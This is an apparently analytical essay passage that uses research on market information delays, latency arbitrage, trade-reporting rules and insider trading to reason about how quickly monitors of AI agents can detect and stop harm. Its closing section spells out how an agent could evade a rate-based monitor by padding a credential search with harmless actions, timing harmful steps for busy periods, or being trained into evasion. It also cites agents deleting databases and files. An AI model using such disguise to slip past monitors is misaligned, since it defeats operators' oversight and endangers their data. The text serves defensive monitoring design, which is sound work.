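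Baidya and colleagues also built a small monitor that estimates the chance of failure after each turn, then either raises an alert or waits. Its operator can choose how much accuracy to give up for an earlier alert. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by calling apps, its best accuracy was 78.8%, about the same as the 78.5% for a monitor built on a leading language model. But the small monitor took 0.11 seconds per decision, while one using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 3.5 seconds. An agent working at two actions a second would take seven more actions while the GPT-5.2 monitor processed one.

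A monitor can avoid some of that waiting by reading and reasoning at the same time. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, tested this on 34 system-monitoring tasks, where an agent had to find faults such as memory leaks in a live stream of logs. Their asynchronous agent kept receiving new entries while it reasoned about earlier ones. It solved 19 of the tasks (55.9%), answering after seeing 55.5% of the events on average. The same model solved 21 (61.8%) when it worked in the usual way and received all the events before answering. A third version, which alternated between reading and reasoning and could answer early, solved 16 and answered after seeing 58.7% of the events on average.

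Answering at about the halfway point therefore led to two fewer correct answers, though 34 tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely. In an earlier attempt, the model's accuracy was below 10%. It dwelt on unrelated issues and fell behind the logs, even though it had immediate access to everything, until the researchers told it to consider only resource problems and keep its reasoning short.

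Signals from inside the model can appear earlier than signs in its behaviour. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, ran three small language models as agents in a crafting game and a simulated online shop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. They trained probes on the models' activations to predict which runs would fail. In general, the probes were as good after the first round as a behaviour-based predictor was at its best, two or three rounds later. By then, more than a third of the runs had finished. The behaviour in the first round contained almost no useful evidence, so a faster pipeline could not have helped the behaviour-based predictor catch up.

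Checking early and often gives a monitor more chances to stop a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues point out that if two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, together they may let only 96% continue. Showing that a monitor rarely makes this mistake also requires many test runs. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of successful runs survive, an operator needs 299 successful test runs with none of them stopped.

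Early prediction may not carry over to longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that measures of a model's uncertainty on long research tasks clearly separate failed runs from successful ones only near the end. An agent can abandon a bad approach halfway through and recover, so its confidence at that point predicts the outcome poorly, and no monitor can detect a mistake that the agent has not yet made. The paper's result is compatible with that of Ruan and colleagues, who used activations instead of uncertainty measures and whose runs lasted at most 20 rounds.

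Predicting failure is also different from detecting harm. An agent that copies a customer database while completing its assigned task would count as a success in the experiments on failing agents.

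## Does a head start of seconds change who can act on market information?

After a monitor recognises harm, someone still has to hear about it in time to act, and people who read the same record rarely read it at the same moment. Traders have long paid to see information early. Some have bought economic statistics, company filings or price data seconds or milliseconds before the public received them, an arrangement known as paid early access. Economists have measured these traders' gains and the cost to everyone else. That cost depends less on the length of the head start than on how quickly the information goes out of date.

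### Two seconds ahead on a single number

The University of Michigan surveys American households by telephone to produce the Index of Consumer Sentiment, which can move the whole stock market. In 2007 the news company Thomson Reuters bought the exclusive right to distribute the index. About a dozen clients each paid over $6,000 a month to receive the number in machine-readable form at 9:54:58, two seconds before Thomson Reuters's other subscribers. The university put it on its website at 10:00. Thomson Reuters ended the two-second head start in July 2013, under pressure from the New York Attorney General.

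*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examined trading in the E-mini S&P 500 future around 54 releases between January 2009 and June 2013. The future is a heavily traded contract whose value tracks 500 large American companies. In an ordinary second, traders exchanged 87 contracts. At 9:54:58 on release days, they exchanged an average of 2,855, worth about $175 million, followed by 398 in the next second.

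When the index was well below economists' forecasts, the price fell by 10.4 basis points in that first second. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so a trader who sold one contract, worth about $61,000, just before the fall avoided a loss of about $64. When the index was well above the forecasts, the price rose by 6.9 basis points. Between 85% and 89% of the movement came within 200 milliseconds of the first trade, so even a paying client who took half a second to react was trading at the new price.

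Everyone else got the number at 9:55:00. Over the next ten seconds, the average price change was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they could no longer profit from the news. They did not overpay either, because the price already reflected it.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the early release caused this speed by comparing the index with two others from the Institute for Supply Management, which surveys business managers and releases its results to everyone at once. The table shows how many basis points the price moved after a typical surprise (one standard deviation) in the consumer index and in the institute's non-manufacturing index.

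| Index and period | First second | Next four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer sentiment, with early release | 8.26 | −0.44 |
| Non-manufacturing, same years | 8.45 | 3.07 |
| Consumer sentiment, after early release ended | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| Non-manufacturing, same later years | 1.34 | 1.19 |

With the early release in place, the price finished adjusting to consumer sentiment within the first second. It took longer to adjust to the managers' index, and it also took longer to adjust to consumer sentiment after the early release ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that early release made price discovery faster. The fast traders competed among themselves first, which eliminated their advantage by the time the others arrived.

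The comparison is less reliable because the market reacted far less to all of these announcements after July 2013, and more than half of the measured effect comes from the smaller response to the managers' index in that period. The share of the five-second movement that came after the first second is a more reliable measure. It rose from zero to 37% for consumer sentiment and from 27% to 47% for the managers' index.

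People who traded with the fast traders at the old price could also lose money. Hu and colleagues say that ordinary investors were safe as long as they stayed out of the two-second window, but to do that they had to know about it. Thomson Reuters advertised the service to high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, while the wider public learned of it from the press in June 2013. *Tiered Information Disclosure*, which analyzes the same two seconds, finds that traders who accepted other people's offers in that time made substantial profits, which is consistent with higher adverse-selection costs for everyone else. The two findings are compatible because people who read the number late lost nothing by trading late, but anyone with an offer outstanding at 9:54:58 could lose to someone who had read it early.

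### Filings that take minutes to absorb

A company filing takes longer to digest than a single number. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies and their insiders to report major events and share dealings, and posts the reports on a free website, EDGAR. In 2014 a contractor was also sending the reports to about forty subscribers, who each paid roughly $15,000 a year. Both routes were supposed to deliver at the same time, but the website was prone to delays of random length, which gave subscribers an apparently unplanned head start.

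Rogers, Skinner and Zechman (2017), in *Run EDGAR Run*, studied Form 4 filings, in which insiders such as directors report trades in their own company's shares. Subscribers received most of these filings before they appeared on the website. Filings appeared there an average of 40 seconds after the SEC accepted them, according to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Alpha Architect's *Run EDGAR Run* (2015). The research covered more than 18,000 filings, and the subscribers' lead ranged from nothing to over a minute, according to IR Impact's *Fast traders receive SEC filings ‘10 seconds early’* (2014).

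Prices, trading volumes and spreads began to respond about 30 seconds before a filing appeared on the website. If the usual lead was nearer ten seconds, this early movement presumably came from the filings with the longest leads. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and dealers widen it to protect themselves against adverse selection. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #31* describes abnormal spreads of nearly 1.25% in the moment before posting.

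In *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014) used the random delays to test how much a longer head start was worth. Between June and October 2014, they recorded when each filing reached the early readers and when it appeared on EDGAR. Early readers could make a profit of six to nine basis points for every 100 seconds of delay, or $60 to $90 on a $100,000 position. The price barely moved in the first 100 seconds or so, and the early readers had to trade for five to six minutes to cause half of its eventual change. That is more than a thousand times as long as prices took to reflect most of the news in the consumer index.

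These results come from the 3,394 filings, 8% of those by listed companies, where someone traded the company's shares between the two timestamps. The median delay was 151 seconds for these filings and 22 seconds for the rest. Many of the rest came from companies whose shares seldom trade, but in most of the remaining cases the head start was too short for anyone to use.

The early readers also seem to have adjusted how fast they traded to the head start they expected. The speed at which a filing's content entered the price followed the delay they could have expected, for example from the time of day, more closely than the actual delay. Jackson and colleagues take this as a sign of strategic trading. A trader who expects several minutes alone with the news can buy gradually and avoid pushing the price up too soon.

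When the gap exceeded 100 seconds, investors who then read the filing on EDGAR pushed the price too far, and between 20% and 30% of the movement after public posting reversed within four days. The price did not reverse this way after shorter gaps. Jackson and colleagues attribute the reversal to the public not knowing that the news was already old and partly reflected in the price. A visible note of when others had received the filing might have kept late readers from treating it as fresh.

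The SEC could apparently have shortened the delay much earlier. According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in *More on “EDGAR Dissemination”* (2014), the average lag fell from 35 seconds the day before the newspaper exposed the practice to about 2.5 seconds two days after. *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information* (Jiang, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem as largely fixed after that.

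### Races decided in millionths of a second

Speed can matter even when everyone receives the information at once. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, funds that follow the same index are mispriced on other exchanges until dealers update their quotes. Fast traders try to buy at the old prices while the dealers try to cancel those quotes. An exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so someone wins even if they all saw the jump at the same instant and have identical equipment. Economists call this latency arbitrage. The profit opportunity is so mechanical and obvious that traders compete for it mainly on speed.

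Ordinary market data don't show these contests because they record only orders that took effect, so a trader who tried to buy a moment too late doesn't appear in them. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2022) uses the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, which includes notices telling participants that an order or cancellation has failed. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the data, which consist of about 2.2 billion messages covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015.

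The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take an offer at practically the same time, or when one tried to take it while another tried to withdraw it. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day, about one a minute, for the average company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random variations in the exchange's systems put it ahead.

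Around 22% of trading volume in these 100 companies took place in races. Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for 87% of the losses. Of the offers taken in races, these six firms took about 80%, while other firms had posted 58%. So on the whole, money went from slower participants to a few very fast ones.

The average race was worth about £2, and a fifth of them lost the winner money within a second. Together, the races cost investors about half a basis point, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would be 17% cheaper without such races, because dealers would no longer charge for the risk of other traders acting on their outdated quotes. They extrapolate the total to about $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide, with estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race.

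Giving everyone faster data would not remove this cost, because someone would still arrive first. The researchers favour frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them together. Within that interval, arriving a few microseconds earlier gives a trader no advantage.

The method is also useful outside finance. If an operator records only the incidents in which someone stopped an AI agent in time, it will overestimate how fast its responders are. The operator also needs to record failed attempts, such as cancelling a command that had already finished or revoking a token that the agent had already used.

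### A public feed one millisecond behind

American shares trade on about a dozen exchanges, and each must report its best quotes to a central processor, which publishes the best price in the country. The exchanges also sell their own feeds directly to customers, who get the data sooner because it bypasses the processor. A trader with the direct feeds could therefore see the best price change first and trade at the old price with someone who relied on the public feed. Critics of high-frequency trading suspected that much of the industry's profit came from this.

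Bartlett and McCrary (2019) tested the suspicion in *How rigged are stock markets?*, using data on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from August 2015 to June 2016. A new rule required exchanges to report the microsecond at which each quote changed, and the central processors recorded the microsecond at which they handled it. The delay between the two averaged 1,128 microseconds, just over a thousandth of a second. An operator of AI agents can measure the delay in its logs the same way if each entry records both when the action happened and when it was logged.

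Bartlett and McCrary took $3.7 trillion of trades made at the public feed's best price and calculated what the best price would have been with no delay. The two prices were the same for about 97% of the trading. Traders who accepted an existing offer gained slightly from the delay, by $0.0002 a share on average. Bartlett and McCrary explain that a run of buyers tends to push the price up, so a buyer who arrives late in the run benefits from a quote that does not yet reflect the increase.

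That gain came at the expense of whoever had posted the quote. Bartlett and McCrary calculated that a perfectly fast trader could have made $14.4 million before costs, or 39 cents for every $100,000 traded, by trading against every outdated quote. They also looked for signs of the riskless version of the strategy, in which a trader buys at the old price and immediately sells at the new one. Less than 4% of the trades at outdated quotes could have been part of it, for a total profit of about $264,000.

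The delay did little harm because the best price rarely changes within a given millisecond. For the average company, the best buying price in the public feed differed from the true one about 10,000 times a day, nearly always by one cent. Each discrepancy lasted 975 microseconds on average, so the prices differed for about ten seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, or 0.04% of the time. The figures for selling prices are similar. Yet about 3% of the trading took place while the prices differed, because trades and price changes come in bursts. The share of time a record is wrong can therefore be a poor guide to how often it is wrong when people act on it.

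How often a delay matters also depends on the stock. Discrepancies ranged from 334 in a day for General Electric to 159,986 in a day for Apple. Among companies with similar amounts on offer at the best price, those with 10% more quote updates had about 9% more discrepancies.

Bartlett and McCrary caution that their result covers one strategy in one period and leaves out races that begin with a price change in a different market, like the jump in Chicago futures. Aquilina and colleagues count races regardless of what triggered them. Per unit of money traded, the profit they found in London is about eleven times the maximum that Bartlett and McCrary found for outdated public quotes. The difference in which races they count probably explains much of this gap. An ordinary investor on the public feed lost little from its delay, while a dealer with quotes outstanding in many markets faced a much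 larger risk.

### Why an exchange sells speed to only a few

Early access is valuable only while other people lack it, so the seller has a reason to limit how many people get it. *Differential Access to Price Information in Financial Markets* (Easley, O'Hara and Yang, 2016) examines the consequences in a mathematical model of an exchange that sells access to a share's current price.

The model has two kinds of trader. Rational traders each have some private evidence about what the share is worth, but only those who pay can see the price before they trade. Liquidity traders buy and sell for outside reasons, such as needing cash. Let μ be the fraction of rational traders who buy the data and γ their aversion to risk. Three other quantities measure precision, meaning how little something varies: ρᵥ for the share's value, ρₑ for the errors in the private evidence and ρₓ for the amount that liquidity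 traders sell. The data are then worth this much to each buyer:

B(μ) = (1/2γ) × ln(1 + γ²/(μ²ρₓ(ρᵥ + ρₑ)))

As μ grows, the value to each buyer falls, because a price that more traders can see moves closer to the share's true value and leaves less risk for the data to remove. With the values that Easley and colleagues use as an example (γ = 3, ρᵥ = 25, ρₑ = 5 and ρₓ = 4), the formula becomes

B(μ) = (1/6) × ln(1 + 0.075/μ²)

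If every rational trader buys, each will pay at most 0.012, so the exchange earns at most 0.012 per rational trader in the market. If it charges 0.27, only 13.8% buy, but it earns 0.037 per rational trader in the market, about three times as much.

The price contains about a quarter as much information about the share's value as it would if everyone saw the price for free, and liquidity traders lose nearly four times as much. When Easley and colleagues also let traders decide whether to research the company, fewer did, because research and price data are more useful together than separately. Rational traders as a group are better off in the example, even after paying for the data, because they gain more from the liquidity traders.

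This appears to contradict the finding of Hu and colleagues that early release improved price discovery, but they studied a delay that traders could wait out. Thomson Reuters's ordinary subscribers could wait two seconds and then trade at a price that already contained the news, whereas traders in the model who don't pay never see the current price before they trade. The model describes a delay that outlasts the decision, and many delays are much shorter. Its account of the seller's incentives doesn't depend on the length of the delay, though it assumes that the exchange cares only about income from data.

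### Delay relative to what?

A two-second delay left readers of the consumer index with nothing to gain, while a head start of 22 seconds on a company filing usually went unused. A reader's delay matters relative to other readers' delays and to how long the information stays useful. Suppose a trader needs time a to receive a piece of news, understand it and act. The fastest competitor needs time b, and the opportunity would last for time u if nobody took it. When only one trader can have the profit, the trader wins it only if

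a < the smaller of b and u

In a London race, b determines the outcome, and a difference of five microseconds is enough to change who wins. When a head start is too long for others to overcome by reacting quickly to the news, b is again the obstacle. For the public feed in the United States, u was usually so much longer than a millisecond that neither the delay nor the competitors mattered.

The inequality fits company filings less well because their value declines over minutes, so a trader who comes second may still earn something. For filings, it is more useful to compare the delay with how quickly the value declines.

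The same delay can therefore be disastrous or harmless. Just before the press exposed the practice, EDGAR trailed the paid feed by 35 seconds. The table compares that delay with the time limits in several market and computer incidents.

| Event | Time available | 35 seconds as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| Price absorbs most of the news in the consumer index | 0.2 seconds | 17,500% |
| Agent deletes the PocketOS database | 9 seconds | 390% |
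| Claude Code agent deletes 48,000 files | about 100 seconds | 35% |
| Price absorbs half the effect of a filing | 5 to 6 minutes | 10% to 12% |
| Average criminal intruder moves to a second system | 29 minutes | 2% |

A figure above 100% means the reader learns of the event after it is over. Cutting the delay from 35 seconds to one second would gain almost nothing against the average intruder.

### What carries over from traders to monitors

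Traders in a race compete for the same profit, so a faster trader gains at a slower one's expense, but two monitors reading the same agent's log don't compete. If a cloud provider's security team sees an alert ten seconds before the customer does, the customer is no worse off, and is better off if the team stops the agent. For most monitoring, b therefore drops out of the inequality, and there is no reason to spend heavily to beat someone else by microseconds. The $5 billion a year at stake in latency arbitrage therefore can't be used to estimate the value of a faster monitor.

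The comparison with u still holds. For a single irreversible step, u is the protection time in Schwartau's formula. When an agent does damage gradually, the chance to help shrinks over time, much as the value of a filing fell.

The protection that Hu and colleagues found for late readers of the consumer index does not extend to people monitoring an AI agent. Late readers were safe because early readers' trades had already moved the price to reflect the news. Reading an agent's log does not change what the agent does. If the first person to see an alert does nothing, the agent goes on deleting files, and the next reader finds more damage. A head start for one access tier therefore protects the others only if someone in that tier has the authority and the means to stop the agent.

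Real races do occur when an attacker is involved. An access token leaked by an agent works until its owner revokes it, so the owner is racing the thief, and b is the time the thief needs to use the token. A tenth of a second could decide the outcome, as it did for the consumer index. The owner cannot measure b in advance, so they have to plan for a fast thief, such as the intruder in CrowdStrike's data who moved to a second system in 27 seconds.

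An attacker can also plan around a predictable delay, as EDGAR's early readers seem to have done. Someone who uses an agent to steal data, and knows that the monitor reads the log every ten minutes, could start just after one reading and finish before the next. The attacker would always get close to the full ten minutes, so the average wait of five minutes would be the wrong figure for the operator to use. That average fits harm that isn't timed to avoid the monitor, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake.

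## What happens when everyone sees the record late?

Regulators sometimes make the whole market wait for information, often deliberately. The public may learn the price and size of a trade minutes, days or months after the buyer and seller agreed on them. Until then, only the buyer and seller know about the trade, and the effect of the delay depends on how they use that time.

### Why a dealer wants the delay

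Suppose a pension fund sells a dealer $20 million of bonds at $99.80 per $100 of face value, and the dealer hopes to resell them at $100, for a profit of $40,000. If the trade becomes public at once, buyers know what the dealer paid and how much the dealer has to sell. They offer $99.70, and the dealer loses $20,000. A dealer who expects this will pay the fund less or refuse the trade, so on this argument a delay protects the fund too. *Trade Transparency and the London Stock Exchange* (Board and Sutcliffe, 1996) gives the dealer's need for time to unwind a position as the reason for London's delays.

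The argument against delay is that investors who buy from the dealer may pay too much. They don't know that a large holder has just sold $20 million of these bonds, perhaps because it has bad news about the company that issued them. Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2006), in *Transparency and Liquidity*, note that economic theory supports both arguments but doesn't settle which effect is larger.

The London Stock Exchange changed its rules on publishing large trades several times within a few years. Gemmill (1996), in *Transparency and liquidity*, compared 5,987 large share trades from periods when the exchange published them immediately, after 90 minutes or after 24 hours. Prices reached their new level quickly under all three rules. Spreads differed from year to year, but they followed market volatility more closely than publication speed. Gemmill concluded that delay did not make large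 trades cheaper. Board and Sutcliffe (2000), in *The Proof of the Pudding*, found no harm to trading volume or spreads among 60 companies after London moved to faster publication in January 1996.

*Market transparency and intraday trade behaviour in the London Stock Exchange* shows that delayed reports bias the London data by making a large trade's effect on the price look smaller than it was. After correcting for this bias, the study still found no systematic difference between the publication rules.

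Evidence from futures markets is less reassuring. Frino (2021), in *Off‐market block trades*, found that prices moved when a large trade took place and again when the delayed report came out, so the delay had kept some information out of the price. Frino, Galati and Gerace (2022), in *Reporting delays and the information content of off‐market trades*, studied a February 2018 rule change for FTSE 100 futures that removed the right to a one-hour delay for trades of 500 to 3,328 contracts but kept it for larger trades. They conclude that a delay holds information back for as long as it lasts but also encourages people with private information to trade, so prices may end up containing more of it. Their data did not record when the delayed trades took place, so they assumed each happened exactly an hour before its report.

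### What happened when bond prices became public

The United States phased in the publication of corporate bond trades, which gave researchers groups of bonds to compare. From July 2002, dealers had to report every trade to a system called TRACE, run by the industry's self-regulator, now named FINRA. At first FINRA published only trades in the largest and safest bonds, and it asked Goldstein and two fellow economists to test the effects of publication before extending it to other bonds.

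Goldstein and colleagues matched 90 pairs of medium-grade bonds by industry, age, time to maturity and trading activity, then chose one of each pair at random. FINRA began publishing trades in the chosen bonds in April 2003 and kept the others private. For trades of roughly $100,000 to $250,000, spreads fell by 22 or 38 basis points more on the published bonds than on their partners, depending on how they were measured. That saves $440 to $760 on a $200,000 trade. Neither the largest trades nor a separate group of 30 rarely traded bonds showed a significant difference. Publication did not increase trading in any of the bonds.

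The experiment may understate the benefit, because costs also fell for the bonds whose prices stayed private. Once investors can see what one bond sold for, they can bargain harder over a similar one. In *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman estimate that trading costs fell by about 50% for the first bonds that TRACE covered and by 20% for bonds it did not cover.

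Dealers had warned most strongly about risky, rarely traded bonds, which FINRA left until last. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2019) also covers the later stages. It found that publication cut the cost of buying and reselling a bond by 18.5% across all stages, for an estimated total saving of about $600 million a year. In the last stage, which consisted mostly of risky bonds, costs fell by 22.9%, but the number of trades fell by 71.1%.

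That drop came from trades below $100,000, whereas the dealers had predicted damage to trading in large positions. The total value traded did not change significantly. For the first eleven months of this stage, FINRA also delayed publishing trades above $1 million in the least active risky bonds by two or four business days. The small trades that disappeared were not covered by this delay, and dealers had no obvious need for it because those trades left them with little to sell. It is unclear why the small trades disappeared.

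Prompt publication may also have made bond prices less informative. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) finds that once a bond's trades became public, its price predicted less accurately whether the company would default within two years. A likely reason is that investors who had researched the company traded less when others could copy them.

### Dealers sell faster when they have less time

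Between 2002 and 2006, FINRA cut the time a dealer had to report a trade from 75 minutes to 45, then 30, then 15. Most bond trades were published as soon as the report arrived. *Receiving Investors in the Block Market for Corporate Bonds* (Jacobsen and Venkataraman, 2023) examines what dealers did in the time they still had, using trades of more than $15 million. A dealer typically resold such a block to three or four other investors. Some bought before the original trade became public and others afterwards, so the researchers could compare prices within the same block.

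Investors who traded with the dealer after publication got terms 5 to 11 basis points better than those who traded before it. Under the 75-minute rule, the average loss was 16 basis points before publication and 7 after, a difference of $8,100 on a typical $9 million purchase. The dealer's margin shrank by a similar amount, from 30 basis points to 22. Some of this gap may arise because a dealer probably calls the keenest buyers first, and they accept worse prices. In 2021, still under the 15-minute rule, the gap was only 2 basis points.

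The original sellers did about as well after trade reporting began as before, although dealers often defend the delay on the sellers' behalf. The dealers also stayed in the market. They handled about as many blocks when the reporting limit fell to 45 minutes and then to 30, and about 12% fewer when it fell to 15.

Under all four limits, dealers sold about 20% of a block before publication, even though the average time to publication fell from 25 minutes to 14. On those averages, they sold almost 80% faster in the shorter period. At their original pace, they would have sold only about 11% of the block in 14 minutes.

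The exposure formula treats the rate of harmful actions as fixed. On that assumption, cutting the latency from 25 minutes to 14 should reduce exposure by 44%, but someone who knows the deadline can raise the rate enough to cancel the whole reduction.

Some dealers also missed the deadline. Jacobsen and Venkataraman found that 4% to 7% of all trades were reported late, compared with 10% to 13% of blocks of at least $30 million, where secrecy is most valuable. Slow paperwork alone would not explain this difference.

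### How long the public waits now

FINRA has considered both longer and shorter delays. In 2019 it proposed a trial in which large bond trades would stay private for 48 hours, and in 2022 it proposed publishing within one minute. The SEC approved the one-minute rule in 2024, but it never took effect. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rule 6730* (2025) let FINRA keep the 15-minute limit instead. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-17* says that dealers had raised further concerns about the shorter limit. Dealers must still report trades as soon as practicable, and within 15 minutes at most.

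FINRA also delays publishing the exact size of the largest trades. The public sees the price promptly, but the size of a trade above $5 million in a safer bond, or $1 million in a riskier one, appears only as "5MM+" or "1MM+". FINRA publishes the exact size six months after the end of the quarter. A buyer can therefore learn the going price without learning how much the dealer has left to sell.

European rules allow longer waits. *PS24/14* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reduces the number of delays but keeps some to protect dealers from "undue risk". According to PwC, the delays for large bond trades run from one day to three months. The European Union's markets authority, ESMA (2026), announced that from 4 May 2026 the size of medium trades in certain heavily traded government bonds could stay private until the end of the day.

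### Ten days to keep buying

A delay can also benefit someone who knows more than the rest of the market. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company and wants to influence its management must disclose this in a public filing called Schedule 13D. For decades, investors had ten days to file after crossing 5%, and could keep buying shares in the meantime from people who didn't know about their plans.

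The form lists the investor's trades over the previous sixty days. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, used these lists to reconstruct the buying behind 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010. Before crossing 5%, the investors bought on about 35% of trading days and added 0.3% of the company's shares each time. After crossing it, they bought on 57% of trading days and added 0.8% each time. By the day they filed, they held 7.7% on average.

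The share price then rose about 3% more than the market over two days, so people who sold just before the filing missed that gain. The average investor made $1.13 million on a $30 million stake.

These figures also provide an argument for the delay. The investor profits by pressing the company to change, which raises the share price for every remaining shareholder too. Among the largest fifth of companies, shareholders gained $46.2 million in an average case and the investor only $3.0 million. If earlier disclosure made the stake more expensive, some investors might not start a campaign at all. Whether a shorter deadline helps shareholders overall depends on how many campaigns it prevents and how much more the sellers receive.

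The SEC has since shortened the deadline to five business days, effective February 2024. The old deadline included weekends, so the change is smaller than it sounds. For example, Icahn Capital crossed 5% of Chesapeake Energy on Thursday 17 May 2012 and filed on Friday 25 May, by which time it held 7.56%. Under the new rule it would have had to file by Thursday 24 May, one day earlier than it did. We can't tell from the older filings how investors behave under the new deadline, and some may buy faster, as the bond dealers did.

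The deadline for company insiders changed much more. Until 2002, a director who bought company shares on 1 March generally had until 10 April to report the purchase. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 cut the limit to two business days. The price movements that Rogers and colleagues measured show that reports still contained new information for investors even after that delay.

### Hiding in a published record

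Faster disclosure gives the public more information only if the insider's trades remain as informative as before. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, modelled an insider whose trades each become public soon afterwards, and found that the insider adds random trades.

The simplest version has two rounds of trading. In each round, the insider and some uninformed traders place orders, and dealers set a price after seeing only the total. Everyone then learns what the insider ordered, and the dealers adjust the price before the second round. The insider's first order is

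x₁ = β(v − p₀) + z

where v is the true value of the share, p₀ is the starting price and β is how strongly the insider trades on the difference. The last term, z, is a random number of shares to buy or sell. The second order has no random part because the insider has no later profit to protect.

Suppose the difference between the share's true value and its price has a standard deviation of $10, and the uninformed traders' combined orders have a standard deviation of 2,000 shares. The model then gives a β of about 141 shares per dollar and a z with a standard deviation of 1,414 shares. If the insider knows that the share is worth $5 more than its price, the first order is to buy 707 shares on average. But z, the random part of the order, varies enough that the insider sells in 31% of cases.

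The table shows the insider's expected profit with and without disclosure. It also shows the expected profit of an insider who must disclose but doesn't disguise the first order.

| Rule and strategy | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | $9,233 | $8,319 | $17,552 |
| Disclosure, no disguise | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Disclosure, with random trades | $7,071 | $7,071 | $14,142 |

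Without the random part, everyone could work out exactly what the share was worth from the published order, and the insider would make no profit in the second round. With it, the insider makes $2,929 less in the first round but earns $7,071 in the second.

The dealers also can't assume that the insider's order is undisguised. If they treated every published order as a true sign of what the insider knows, the insider could sell a few shares despite good news, wait for the price to fall, and buy heavily in the second round. In the model's solution, the dealers allow for just enough disguise that the insider expects the same total profit whatever the size of the first order. The insider is willing to choose part of that order at random only because the expected profit is the same.

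Disclosure still cuts the insider's profit in this model, but by 19% rather than the 43% it would if the insider disguised nothing. Uninformed traders lose that much less, since the insider's profit comes from them. Prices also become accurate sooner. After the first round, the public's uncertainty about the share's value, measured as variance, has fallen by half, compared with 31% when the insider's order stays secret. With many rounds of trading instead of two, the cut in profit approaches half.

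All of this describes a perfectly calculating insider, so it is not evidence that real directors trade at random. It does show that a complete, accurate and prompt record can still mislead people if the person it describes knows they will read it.

### Warning signs that fall when they should rise

People who cannot see who is trading look for indirect signs. One common measure is how far the price moves for a given amount of buying or selling. Dealers who suspect that a trader is better informed should move their prices more, so a large move is supposed to indicate adverse selection.

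Collin-Dufresne and Fos could test the warning because the Schedule 13D filings showed on which days informed investors had bought shares. On those days the measure was almost 30% lower than on other days in the same sixty-day period. Trading also looked unusually safe by other common measures. Yet the shares gained 0.62% relative to the market on days when the investors bought, and lost 0.04% on days when they didn't.

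The published version of *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) gives two explanations. The investors chose days when the shares were easy to trade, and they used limit orders, which offer to trade at a set price that someone else must accept. A limit order moves the price less than an order filled immediately at whatever price is available.

The investors were more likely to buy when trading was heavy across the whole stock market. A single investor could hardly have caused that, though the investors' own buying may also have made the shares look easier to trade. The measures failed largely because they were based on the assumption that informed trades happen at random times, while these investors had up to sixty days or more to choose when to buy.

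### Would an AI agent adapt?

An activist investor knows the filing deadline before buying any shares and can plan around it, but an AI agent can adapt to a review only if it can observe the review or its developer has trained it against one.

Whether an agent can observe the review depends on how the operator set it up. When Claude Code's check refuses a command, the agent receives the reason, so it learns something about what the check allows while it is still working on the task. If the review happens the next day, the agent gets no feedback from it during the task. The agent might still find the review schedule in its instructions or a configuration file, or read about earlier alerts in notes saved from a previous task.

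Training can adapt an agent to review that it doesn't know about. Suppose a developer gives a lower score to every training run that a monitor flags. Training strengthens the behaviour that scores well, including harmful behaviour the monitor missed, so the result could resemble the insider's disguise.

An agent could disguise a harmful search fairly easily by adding harmless actions. In the earlier CUSUM example, an agent hunting for access tokens opened credential files in 14.5% of its actions, compared with 10% in normal work. If it added 45 harmless actions to every 100, it would open 14.5 credential files in 145 actions, or exactly 10%. That monitor could then never distinguish the search from normal work, however long it watched. The insider gives up $2,929 of first-round profit for a disguise, while the agent only takes 45% longer. A limit on the total number of actions would make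 this disguise harder, and a monitor that recorded whether each file was relevant to the task would still detect the search.

An agent could also benefit from timing, as the activist investors did. Access to credential files attracts little attention while a company is moving its passwords to a new system. A monitor that allows for busy periods would be least sensitive then, so an adapting agent would choose that time to act.

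Accidents aren't timed to avoid detection. The agent that destroyed Grigorev's course platform announced the command before running it, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that the PocketOS agent timed its deletion to avoid anyone. The rate of accidental harmful actions doesn't depend on the deadline, so shortening the latency achieves the full reduction that the exposure formula predicts. The evidence from dealers and insiders applies to agents that deliberately pursue a harmful goal, agents whose training has rewarded evasion, and people who use agents to do harm.

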